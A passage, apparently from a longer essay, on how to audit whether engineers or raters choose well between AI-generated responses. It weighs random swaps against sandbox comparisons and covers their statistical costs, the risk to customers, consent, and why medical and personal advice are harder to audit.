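One random probe per task is almost as good as full feedback here. Much of its advantage over deployment-only feedback comes from testing separately, so that leftover code from other configurations doesn't distort the result. If earlier choices have no lasting effect, the limit on extra failures in 10,000 tasks is about 170 for both probes and deployment-only feedback, compared with about 60 for full feedback. In tests with database questions where nothing carried over, full feedback did best and the other two performed similarly.

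These are upper limits, so real systems may do much better. They apply to an algorithm that chooses at random with known probabilities. It can learn from live results alone because it always has some chance of trying an option it currently rates lower. An engineer who merges whichever patch looks better never chooses at random, and a swap audit adds that random choice. The analysis covers choosing among a few fixed options, so it could help a shop decide which of two assistants to use, but not measure how well the engineer judges each new pair.

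### The price of using a response someone thought worse

A paired audit in a sandbox mostly uses computing time, while a swap audit lets some worse patches reach customers. The harm from swaps depends on how accurately the engineer chooses. If the engineer guesses, swaps do no harm on average. At 60% choice accuracy, 609 swaps cause about 39 extra failures. If the engineer is a perfect judge, each swap lowers the chance of success by 32 percentage points, but about 21 cases in each arm are then enough to show that the engineer isn't guessing, and the swaps cause about seven extra failures. The shop can limit the damage by planning a few early checks and stopping if the rejected patches are clearly worse. It needs a stricter test for this, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely.

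An audit that does little harm on average may still be unacceptable, because one failure could be very serious. The South African lender excluded applicants its officers considered clearly unsuitable, and a shop could similarly refuse to swap in any patch that an engineer thinks might leak customers' data. But this would remove some of the choices engineers feel surest about, so the audit wouldn't show whether their confidence in those choices is misplaced.

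Consent is also difficult. The lender didn't tell applicants that chance had played a part in the decision. But the experiment denied no one a loan they would normally have received, and the applicants had asked for the money. Six to twelve months later, applicants the computer had picked were more likely to have a job and less likely to have gone hungry, though they showed signs of more stress. A swap audit, by contrast, gives someone a response that a rater considered worse than one already available. People who rely on the response should therefore know about the audit in advance and be able to refuse, even if the results then apply only to those who agree.

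A sandbox avoids these problems but may miss important consequences. It can replay recorded orders, but it can't reproduce a customer who gets impatient with the new button and goes elsewhere. If a sandbox is wrong about one patch in ten, at random, an engineer who chooses perfectly will appear to be right on only 83% of decisive pairs, because some of the apparent winners are really sandbox errors. Systematic errors are worse, since they could favor the wrong kind of patch every time. Ordinary merges don't show whether the sandbox is right about rejected patches, but live swaps do. It therefore makes sense to run a large paired audit in the sandbox and check it with a few live swaps of low-risk patches.

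Audits are easiest when the same event can be used to score both responses. If two forecasts give a 70% and a 40% chance that sales will rise next month, both can be scored against the sales figures, whichever one the rater preferred. Forecasts need no sandbox or swap as long as they don't influence the event. Code is nearly as easy to audit when the important failures show up quickly in tests, but much harder when they depend on how thousands of customers behave over several months.

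Medical advice is much harder to audit, because the outcome may take years to appear and swapping in the rejected response could be dangerous. A random choice is easiest to justify when well-informed doctors disagree about which treatment is better and the patient agrees to take part. The audit is then an ordinary clinical trial, with the same costs and safeguards.

People rarely even agree on how to measure the success of personal advice. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a message to an ex can send only one draft, and may not know for months whether it was a good idea. A developer could limit swaps to pairs of drafts that the rater considered almost equally good, so that the user would get a draft that was only slightly worse in the rater's judgment. But the audit would then leave out the choices the rater was most confident about.
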